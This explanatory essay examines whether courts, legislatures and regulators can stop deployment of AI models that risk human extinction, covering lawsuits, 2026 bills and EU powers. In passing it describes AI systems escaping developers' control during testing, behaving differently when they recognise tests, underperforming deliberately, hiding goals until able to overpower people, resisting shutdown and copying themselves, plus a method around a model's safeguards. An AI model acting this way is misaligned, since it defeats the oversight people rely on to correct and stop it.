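Criminal law can punish a person for endangering others even if no one is hurt, as when someone fires a gun towards a crowd and misses. Many American states have an offence of reckless endangerment, often based on the Model Penal Code of 1962. A prosecutor must show that the defendant's conduct may have put another person in danger of death or serious injury, and that the defendant consciously disregarded a "substantial and unjustifiable" risk.

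This offence fits the duty well because it doesn't require a death, and executives can personally face prison even if their company has little money left. An executive who has publicly estimated a 10% chance of catastrophe would also struggle to deny knowing about the danger.

The prosecutor's main problem would be proving beyond reasonable doubt that this particular system created a substantial risk. Jurors in a Russian roulette case can count the bullets in the revolver, but here they would have to rely on experts who disagree enormously. A defence lawyer could point out that even Evan Hubinger and Jacob Coxon consider current models safe in this respect, and would also argue that possible cures for diseases justify some risk. In addition, California, where most of the leading American developers have their headquarters, has no general offence of reckless endangerment.

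Prosecutors have so far looked at more familiar harms. Florida opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI in April 2026 because the suspect in a university shooting had allegedly used ChatGPT beforehand, according to Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development* (2026). In a separate civil complaint, the Florida Attorney General wants to hold Sam Altman personally liable for "utter disregard for the risk to human life".

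### Public nuisance and court orders

A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right the public shares, such as a factory polluting a town's air. Public nuisance law is more promising than negligence law because a court can issue an injunction, an order to stop, before the harm happens.

In 1981 the Illinois Supreme Court upheld an order under nuisance law to close a landfill for toxic chemicals and remove the waste, though nobody had yet been hurt. The court relied on evidence that harm was highly probable. One judge who agreed with the result wrote separately that a lower probability should be sufficient if the possible harm is severe enough. A court would have to reason this way to block a deployment over the risk of extinction, since few experts think any one model is likely to cause it. But this was one judge's opinion, and other courts have been wary of extending nuisance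 law. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court refused to apply it to the sale of opioid painkillers.

Federal courts will normally halt a deployment before trial only if the plaintiff shows that irreparable harm is *likely*, not merely possible. A judge who reads this requirement literally would refuse to stop a system with a 10% chance of killing everyone. California's courts are more flexible, because they weigh the plaintiff's chance of winning together with the harm each side would suffer before the trial.

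### The lawsuits over the Large Hadron Collider

Courts have already heard a claim that an experiment could end the world. In March 2008 Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner sued the US Department of Energy and others in Hawaii to delay the Large Hadron Collider, a machine near Geneva that smashes particles together. They feared it could create a black hole or a strange form of matter that would consume the Earth. They argued that American agencies had failed to study the environmental effects as federal law required.

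The judge dismissed *Sancho v. US Department of Energy* that September, ruling that the law on environmental studies did not apply because the United States had paid for less than a tenth of the project and did not control it. An appeals court agreed in 2010. It added that a speculative fear gave Wagner no right to sue, and that even if the collider destroyed the Earth, the lack of an American study would not be the cause. Neither court decided whether the collider was safe.

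Germany's Constitutional Court rejected a similar complaint in the same year and came closer to addressing the substance. It held that the complainant had to explain how the experiment could plausibly cause the alleged disaster, however large, and that a general distrust of physics was not enough.

In *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the law professor Eric Johnson considered what a judge should do if such a claim got past these preliminary hurdles. A simple cost-benefit test fails, because if the loss is everything, even an absurdly small probability seems to justify an injunction. Judges can't check the calculations themselves, and deferring to experts doesn't work well either, since nearly everyone who understands the physics belongs to a field whose members want the experiment to go ahead.

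Johnson argues that a judge can examine how far the safety argument deserves trust without redoing the science. The judge would ask whether the underlying theory might be defective, whether the work might contain mistakes, whether the researchers were too ready to believe reassuring results, and whether money, careers or loyalty might have influenced them. In the collider case, Johnson was worried that the safety argument had changed. Physicists first thought that such machines could not make black holes. When new theories suggested that they might, physicists replied that the black holes would evaporate at once. Later they added that cosmic rays have struck dense stars for billions of years without destroying them.

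The philosopher Toby Ord and two colleagues explained in *Probing the Improbable* (2008) why the quality of the argument matters so much. If *A* means that a safety argument is sound and *X* is the disaster, then

P(*X*) = P(*X* given *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* given not *A*) × P(not *A*).

Suppose experts report a risk of one in a billion, but one such report in a thousand is badly wrong, and in those cases the risk is one in 10,000. The total risk is then about one in ten million, a hundred times the reported figure. Almost all of it comes from the chance that the experts have made a mistake.

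AI developers would do worse than the physicists on each of Johnson's tests. There is no accepted theory of how to align a superintelligent system, and the developers have far more money at stake. The physicists also insisted that the collider was safe, while some leaders of AI companies say their own technology might kill everyone, so the fear is harder to call speculative. But Sancho and Wagner wanted to stop one identifiable machine. People who sue over AI today mostly fear systems that do not exist yet, so they would find it harder to show that the danger is close enough for a court to act.

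### The lawsuits of 2026

Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists negligence, strict liability and public nuisance among the claims. In September the state asked for a temporary order to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards and approval. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) reports that tech leaders had said they could not slow down unless governments made them, and that the state's lawyers therefore wrote that the defendants had asked the government to "tie them to the mast".

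This is a clever reply to the excuse that others would build it anyway, but Altman supported slowing the whole industry, while Florida's order would bind one company and leave its rivals free to continue. OpenAI answered that it had already paused training its most capable models and that rules should cover everyone. Florida's request was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Eight more states sued OpenAI in October, mainly over harm to ChatGPT's users. They also want a court to bar the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models share human values.

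The broadest case began on 12 November, when Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want the court to ban the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their best current one. The ban would also cover AI systems that autonomously research more capable AI, according to Hetzscholdt (2026), *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*.

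The nonprofits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful and unfair business practices. Their argument has roughly this form:

1. A business practice is unfair if it violates a public policy of the state.
2. California has policies in favour of developing frontier AI safely, preventing public nuisances and protecting computers from intruders.
3. The companies violate these policies by building systems that they admit they may not be able to control.
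4. Therefore a court may order them to stop.

The nonprofits also cite a California law that bars developers from escaping responsibility by arguing that their AI acted autonomously. Matthew Platkin, the former New Jersey attorney general who filed the case, says it is "patently illegal" for a company to develop and release products it knows are unsafe, according to Orlando Advocate's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*.

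A private plaintiff can sue under this law only if it has lost money or property. Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* reports that the nonprofits claim to have diverted resources from other work to deal with the harms of AI. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 2023 from a doctors' association that had spent staff time opposing an insurer's policy, so the nonprofits may well meet this requirement.

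The freeze itself will be much harder to win. Meta declined to comment and the other companies did not immediately respond, but they can argue that the legislature considered banning dangerous deployments and chose disclosure rules instead, so a judge should not impose the ban through a general unfair-competition statute. When a Hawaii resident sued earlier to keep ChatGPT out of the state until OpenAI proved its safety measures, the company called AI regulation a "political question" for Congress and the president, according to Today Headline's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*.

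Hetzscholdt thinks the nonprofits have good evidence of safety problems but objects that they treat incomplete understanding as if it were a lack of control. People use some medicines under supervision without fully understanding them. The freeze also differs from the duty not to deploy because it would depend on a system's capability rather than its danger. The freeze would forbid a more capable model even if that model were demonstrably safer.

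California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI four days later with a narrower case that relies mainly on past events. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices and created a public nuisance by testing dangerous models in a flawed environment. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

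OpenAI replies that California is singling it out over a problem every major lab has identified, and says it has investigated the incidents openly and strengthened its safeguards, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

The state wants OpenAI to surrender profits from the alleged misconduct and pay up to $2,500 for each violation. If each of 80 incidents counted once against each of the two named defendants, the penalties would be only $400,000, though a court might count violations differently. The injunction matters more, and California has an advantage over the nonprofits in seeking one. If a statute provides for an injunction and the state shows that it will probably win, courts presume that delay would harm the public more than the order would harm the defendant.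 A victory would probably lead to stricter testing at one company, but it would not settle whether anybody may deploy a system that could kill everyone.

### Laws that tried to state the duty

California's legislature passed a version of the duty in 2024. Under the bill, SB 1047, a developer could not release a covered model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as mass deaths from a biological weapon. The ban extended to internal use, except for training, reasonable evaluation and legal compliance. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train and cost more than $100 million to train.

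Negligence law commonly uses the word "unreasonable", but the bill set no numerical threshold for it. A judge would have had to weigh the danger against the benefits, which is the question Bostrom and Häggström disagree about. The bill also put the burden of proof on the attorney general, not the developer.

Anthropic objected to an early version of the bill and wanted the law to punish companies for actual catastrophes instead of enforcing rules beforehand. Weil replied that punishment after the fact cannot work for extinction, and that following the best current practices may not be enough when nobody has solved alignment. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He argued that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting.

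In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which would have prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model if this would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, but only after legislators agreed to amend it. The 2026 amendments removed the ban before it took effect.

| Law | Ban on dangerous deployment | Main requirements | Status |
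|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Yes, if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Safety plan, outside audits, ability to shut models down | Vetoed in 2024 |
| RAISE Act as first passed, New York | Yes, if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Safety plan, incident reports within 72 hours | Replaced by the amended version |
| RAISE Act as amended, New York | None | Published safety plan, incident reports within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
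| SB 53, California | None | Published safety plan, incident reports usually within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers | In force since 1 January 2026 |

SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after his veto, requires a large developer to follow the safety plan it publishes and forbids it to make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. But the company writes the plan and can weaken it later, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons. A developer could accurately report a 5% risk of extinction, follow a plan that permitted such a risk, and deploy the system without breaking this law. Bills pending in Congress would go further.

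### Do human rights oblige states to act?

International law mostly binds states, so it cannot directly forbid a company to release a model. It might oblige governments to stop the company. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that it does:

1. States have a duty to protect the right to life, including against threats from private companies.
2. Under the precautionary principle, a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing action against serious or irreversible harm.
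3. This principle is a general principle of international law.
4. AI may cause human extinction, which would be irreversible.
5. Therefore states must already regulate AI to reduce this risk, even though nobody knows how large it is.

The claim about the right to life has good support. In 1993 methane exploded at a rubbish tip in Istanbul and killed 39 people, two years after experts had warned the authorities. The European Court of Human Rights held Turkey responsible because its officials knew, or should have known, of a real and immediate danger and did too little about it. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, goes further and says a state can violate the right to life by neglecting a reasonably foreseeable threat even if nobody dies. That reading would avoid the problem that no one can complain after an extinction, but the committee's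 interpretations are not binding.

It is less certain that courts would consider the risk of extinction from AI real and immediate enough to trigger the duty. Opponents of the Large Hadron Collider also invoked the right to life before the European Court of Human Rights in 2008, but it refused to order a halt. Claims about AI have much more expert support, but judges would still have to decide whether a risk that depends on future systems is immediate enough.

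The claim that the precautionary principle binds every state is the weakest step. Many environmental treaties include the principle, and governments endorsed a version of it in the non-binding Rio Declaration of 1992. In 1998 the appeals body of the World Trade Organization declined to decide whether the principle had become general international law. The International Court of Justice wrote in 2010 that a precautionary approach might help to interpret a river treaty but did not reverse the burden of proof. A year later, the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw a trend towards making the approach part of customary law, which binds states because they consistently follow it as law. The United States has long denied that the principle is customary law.

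Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that the precautionary principle's exact legal meaning is still debated. They are probably right about where the law is heading, but the trend has not yet become a rule, and most of the precedents concern the environment. A safer argument would start from the established duty to protect life and use precaution only to work out how much care that duty requires. States that ignored warnings from leading researchers and the companies themselves would then struggle to show that they had been careful. States could still choose how to respond, for example by requiring testing or licensing, and would not necessarily have to ban anything.

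Enforcement of the treaty on civil and political rights is weakest in the countries that develop most frontier AI. China has signed it but never ratified it. The United States ratified it in 1992 but declared that its main provisions could not be enforced in American courts without further legislation. An American who wanted a judge to stop a deployment would therefore have to rely on domestic law.

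## What can a government do to stop a particular model?

The US government has already taken a frontier model off the market without going to court. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and gave the less restricted version, Claude Mythos 5, to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off every foreign national from both models. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* explains that the order covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, although the order did not demand a general shutdown.

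According to Perez's reconstruction of the episode in *The Law of Stop*, the department never published the order, and its legal basis is unknown. The government cited a demonstrated way around the safeguards but disclosed no specific national security finding. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

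The government restored access in stages, and by 26 June it had loosened the restrictions on Mythos 5. Anthropic trained a classifier, a program that screens requests, to block the demonstrated method. The Commerce Department ended the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Directive to suspend access to Anthropic models Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

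So a government can act within days of a release, but export controls are a poor way to prevent extinction because they restrict who may use a technology without banning it for everyone. Anthropic's American staff could lawfully have gone on using both models, and a system that might escape human control is no safer when they use it. A company that could check its users' nationality would also have kept selling to Americans.

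Anthropic had little protection if the order was a mistake. If the government issued it under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the company could not have used the ordinary procedure for challenging a federal agency in court, because Congress exempted decisions under that law from that procedure.

### A delay by request

The administration also asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6. OpenAI complied under protest in late June, though no law required it to, and had released the model by 9 July. Perez traces the government's influence to voluntary testing agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024. But OpenAI had also just seen the government force a rival's models off the market, so it had reason to fear a similar order if it refused.

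An executive order of 2 June asked companies to let the government test their most powerful models for up to 30 days before release. A draft had allowed 90 days, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). Under the final text, nothing in this arrangement authorises mandatory licensing. The order is mainly about hacking, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified benchmark of cyber abilities to decide which models it covers. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, objects that outsiders cannot find out where the threshold lies or whether the agency applies it consistently.

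A government's request may be enough to get a two-week delay. But the company can refuse, and requests are much less reliable when it believes its model will cure cancer or that a rival is about to release something similar.

### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez also studied what happens when AI systems cause harm, using the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses since 2003. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classified 1,400 incidents by answering a fixed set of questions. Perez resolved their disagreements under rules written beforehand and decided the hardest cases personally. Perez then excluded 187 incidents in which the AI was only incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

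Nothing stopped the system in 972 of these 1,213 cases, about 80%. In the other 241, companies withdrew a system 76 times, government agencies ordered a halt 58 times, and courts did so 41 times. Platforms or cloud providers cut a system off 34 times, and a built-in technical cut-off worked 32 times.

Perez judged that in 632 of the 972 incidents, people could have stopped the system if they had not lacked either the legal authority (506 incidents) or the technology (126). But for agentic systems, which pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision, people lacked the technology in 30 of 35 cases. A system capable of killing everyone would almost certainly be agentic, so a law that gives officials the power to stop it may not be enough.

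The 80% figure is weak evidence about AI systems in general, because the database mostly records things that went wrong, and a system that somebody stops in time rarely makes the news. Perez also does not count a company's withdrawal of a system after the harm was complete. The two models' answers matched on what had stopped a system in 80% of incidents, but on whether a stop was feasible in only 60%. Perez classified harms from deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps by convention, which raises the share of cases in which authority was missing. Only two of the 1,213 incidents involved a system that resisted attempts to stop it, so the study offers almost no evidence about such systems, which matter most for extinction.

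Perez then examined forty laws, standards and company policies, and found only seven with a binding requirement about stopping an AI system or service. Vietnam's law is the most complete, because it specifies what developers must do after a serious incident and lets the authorities suspend the system themselves. The only American law among the seven, California's AI Transparency Act, requires developers to revoke the licence of a customer who disables the labelling of AI-generated content. Only one of the seven, a European one, covers general-purpose models like Claude and GPT.

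### Approval before release

Congress is considering several ways to fill this gap but has enacted none. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three most serious bills. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026. It would require pre-deployment approval, also called licensing, which means a developer could not release an advanced model until the regulator agreed. Independent organisations would test the models. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect formalise the administration's current informal practice.

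Licensing puts the burden of proof on the developer, because the model stays off the market if the regulator does nothing. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would require a review but put the burden on the government. The NSA would have 30 days to review a model and could take 30 more, and the developer would generally have to follow its recommendations. But the developer could go ahead if the government missed its deadline, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

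Suppose companies finish six models while the government has enough staff to review four. Licensing would make the other two wait, while the Gottheimer bill may let them reach the public without a complete review. Letting them through protects companies from slow officials, which is reasonable if the worst outcome is a faulty product but not if it is extinction. The NSA would look for abilities that help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological and radiological weapons, so it might pass a model whose main danger was its own goals.

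Approval for release also comes late, because by then a company may have used the model for months to write its software and design the model's successor.

### Suspension for imminent catastrophic risk

The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", and a company that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The July 2026 version of the bill, by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would also license independent organisations to assess the largest developers. It would not require approval for each release.

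How useful this power is depends on how the law defines an imminent catastrophic risk. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must be of a kind the Act lists, such as the model helping with a weapon or escaping its developer's control. The risk is imminent if it is "present or impending".

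On a literal reading, only the risk has to be present. A finished model with a 5% chance of killing everyone poses a present risk, even if the deaths would be years away. A developer would answer that "imminent" normally refers to harm that is about to happen, and a court might agree.

Through another definition, Congress would leave the dispute about benefits to private organisations. As assessors, they would have to judge whether a developer reduces risk to an acceptable level, meaning that an AI model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An assessor who reasoned as Bostrom does in his simple model could accept a very large risk. If people have 40 years left on average, deploying an AI model with a 5% chance of killing everyone would raise life expectancy as long as survivors could expect more than 40/0.95, or about 42.1 years, which is just over two extra years. An assessor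 who gave weight to consent or future generations would reject the same AI model.

The July bill also requires these assessments only of developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. A well-funded company that tried to build superintelligence before selling anything would be exempt. The bill defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, and the regulator could raise this number but not lower it. If better methods later allowed a company to build an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the computing power, the bill would not cover it.

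Trahan has since revised the bill. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the July version would have blocked new state rules on audits, risk disclosure and incident reports, but the revision, as described in a summary from 19 November, would keep state laws that protect people better. Hashim and colleagues note that the revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards and that Obernolte has not formally joined it.

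### Evaluators inside the company

The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft by two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three bills. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before both internal and public deployment. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The bill comes closer than the other two to the duty not to deploy, because it covers use inside the company and gives the decision to someone other than the developer.

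The draft would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, limit how quickly a company's models become more capable, or the resources used to build them. For example, if a company had used 10²⁷ calculations to train its last model, CAISI might allow at most twice as many for the next. Inspectors could check this fairly easily. But if the company's methods also became twice as efficient, the new model could be as capable as one trained by the old methods with four times the last model's computing power. A limit on capabilities would avoid this problem, but it depends on tests, and a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. CAISI could also require a certain level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

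Hashim and colleagues worry most about the delay, since most of the bill's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law. According to Christiano, OpenAI thinks AI might be able to automate all of its research in about that time. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but only for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", according to a press release from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Officials would have to decide whether a 5% chance of a disaster at an unknown date is an immediate danger.

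### Proof before a court

Anthropic has proposed a weaker power. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that the company had been showing to members of Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department.

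To stop the model, the department would then have to persuade a federal court, which would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators. The judge would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public.

The June order is the best argument for this design. The government took two models off the market without publishing its reasons, and a judge would have required some. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, accepts that the administration treated the company capriciously but thinks the draft puts the company's business interests before safety. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft tells the judge to weigh the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of failing to block it. The danger would still count, because the government has to prove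 a serious risk before the weighing starts. But a judge who found a 5% risk of extinction proven would then be told to consider the developer's losses but not how much worse extinction is than a billion dollars of damage.

Evaluators could also certify themselves and take payment from the companies they evaluate. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects auditors to compete by offering the cheapest and least troublesome audits. The draft would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending models over catastrophic risk, which could leave the public with fewer ways to block a model than it has now.

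Hashim says the draft has good provisions on company security, escapes from test environments and automated AI research. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough". Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that the outline for legislation Amodei published on 30 November would let the government block models that fail independent safety tests.

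### Shutdown after an incident

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, deals with systems already running. Companies would have to keep the ability to slow down or shut down their most powerful systems and report serious incidents within 15 days. The Department of Homeland Security could then order a slowdown or shutdown, after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. A company that defied an emergency order could owe $20 million a day.

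The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, allows for milder steps than switching everything off, such as moving an operation to a backup or to an earlier version of the system. It also directs officials to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. This is sensible, because a sudden halt could harm a hospital or power grid that depends on a model.

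But the government could act only after a "covered incident". According to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*, that means a loss of control, or unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. If a system hid its goals until it was strong enough to overpower people, the government might be unable to stop it after the first incident.

The bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others, so it may well not have applied to the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI disclosed two days before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill. The bill also applies only if the operator earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. A new model has no such earnings, so the bill might not cover the most advanced systems while nobody yet knows how dangerous they are.

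The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu acknowledges that the bill would not reach open-weight models, which people can download and run on their own computers. Once thousands of people have copies, an order to the developer no longer stops the model, so any effective power over such models has to apply before release.

A shutdown capacity is still worth having, since Perez found that for agentic systems the missing element was usually technical. Perez recommends having it at every point where people can halt a system, and letting authorities give emergency orders to the companies that supply the computing infrastructure. If a developer lost control of its model, the cloud provider might still be able to stop it by cutting off its servers, provided the model had not already copied itself elsewhere.

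### The European Union's power over models

Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, a power that American regulators lack. A company that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to METR's *Frontier AI Regulations*, the safety rules generally cover companies that train a model with at least 10²⁵ calculations and deploy it in the EU.

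Before it acts, the Commission can evaluate a model itself and hold a formal dialogue with the company. If the company offers suitable safeguards, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. The company can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts.

Companies that sign a voluntary code of practice go further in one respect, by promising not to put a model on the market if its systemic risks are unacceptable. The code lists loss of control as a systemic risk. But each company judges for itself what is acceptable, so the promise works like a company's own safety policy, though a regulator monitors it.

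The Commission has power over the European market, so it could keep a dangerous model from customers in Paris while the developer went on using it in San Francisco. Losing several hundred million potential customers is a strong commercial reason to make a model safer, but a European ban would not save Europeans if the model escaped from an American data centre.

### One dangerous model under each design

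Suppose a developer has finished training a model, and its own staff estimate a 5% chance that it will kill everyone. That is 400 million expected deaths. Nothing has gone wrong so far. Managers think the benefits justify the risk and want to use the model inside the company next week and release it next month.

| Law or proposal | Who decides | What allows a stop | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
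| Export-control order, as in June 2026 | Commerce Department | A judgement about national security | Foreigners lose access, but American staff can keep using the model |
| MONITOR Act | New regulator in the Commerce Department | The developer has no approval | No release unless the regulator agrees; internal use probably continues |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Commerce secretary | An imminent catastrophic risk | The secretary could probably suspend the model, including internal work on it |
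| SAFE AI Act draft | Commerce secretary | The model fails federal standards or poses an immediate danger | Blocked before internal use once the standards apply; uncertain for the first 18 months |
| Anthropic's leaked draft | Federal court | The government proves an imminent risk of a listed kind | Uncertain, because the judge may not consider the risk imminent |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security | A serious incident has already happened | No order |
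| EU AI Act | European Commission | Concern about a systemic risk | Off the European market, but still in use elsewhere |

The table assumes that the government knows about the 5% estimate. It might not, since managers who know that such a number could lead to a suspension have a reason to discourage staff from writing it down. The SAFE AI Act draft deals with this best, because government evaluators inside the company could talk to staff and examine the model themselves. The other American designs depend more on what developers, paid assessors or whistleblowers choose to report.

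If the staff had put the risk of everyone dying at 0.1%, the expected deaths would still number eight million, but a judge or minister would find it much harder to call the danger imminent. Only licensing and federal standards allow officials to block a model without first showing that a disaster is near.

A rule like that is also the most likely to block harmless models. Aviation regulators face a similar choice after crashes. In 2019 the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded every Boeing 737 MAX in the country on preliminary evidence, after two crashes linked to the same software. Airlines lost money, but few people now think the regulator should have waited for proof. Officials cannot wait for a first disaster before blocking an AI model that could kill everyone.

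### When a model may return

A government that can stop a model also needs a procedure for lifting the halt. Perez found that none of the forty instruments fully specifies how officials should coordinate a halt, what evidence they must preserve, or when a system may start again.

The June case was easy in this respect because the government had identified a specific weakness, and Anthropic built a defence against it that people could test. If the fear is that a model has hidden goals, there may be no such fix. A company could retrain the model and see better behaviour in every test without knowing whether its goals had changed or it had become better at hiding them.

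The answer therefore depends on what happens if the evidence stays unclear. With licensing, the model stays off the market, though the developer can improve it and apply again. Under Anthropic's draft, a court's order would presumably last until the court changed it, and the developer could request a change as soon as it had new evidence. Under the FRONTIER Act's July text, assessors need a procedure for prescribing corrections and checking that the developer has made them, which would give the secretary a basis for lifting a suspension. A suspension that expired automatically after 90 days would be the worst choice for extinction risk, because the model could return while the evidence was still unclear.

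### Who would do the testing

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a requirement for review before release is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to carry it out. Since there are only about five frontier developers, it suggests that government testing could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

Testers also need access to the model's internals. The Future of Life Institute (2026), commenting on draft EU rules, describes an evaluation in which nobody could have detected deliberate underperformance without access to the model's internal reasoning. Outside evaluators usually get only the kind of access customers have.

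The independence of CAISI, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is in doubt. In June, White House officials told it to stop publishing its assessments of models, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. A White House with political control of the centre might allow a dangerous model because it wanted to win a race with China, or block a safe one because it was feuding with the company that made it.

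### What is likely to become law

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They could pass a bill in the House without Republican votes, but in the Senate they would normally need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that end a debate. If President Trump vetoed the bill and every member voted, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him. A bill with Republican sponsors therefore has an advantage, and Lieu wants Congress to pass the Kill Switch Act before the end of the current session. That bill has the best chance of passing soon, but it would do nothing about the 5% model until after an incident.

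The administration prefers voluntary commitments. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the administration announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, and that the vice president praised the choice to work with AI companies instead of regulating them. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has since set 31 December as the deadline for frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors.

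Auditors could make it harder for a company to hide a 5% estimate. But Perez notes that the Accord has no provision for stopping a model, so a developer could receive an alarming audit and deploy the system anyway without breaking its commitments.

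## Could superintelligence be banned, at home and between states?

Most of the bills described so far would have officials judge models one at a time. Two bills from September 2026, one American and one British, would forbid anyone from building superintelligence. Both also seek an international ban, since a superintelligent system built abroad could kill people everywhere.

### The American bill

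Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and introduced it on 23 September. It would permanently ban the development and deployment of superintelligence. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), it would also immediately pause work on advanced AI, meaning systems trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

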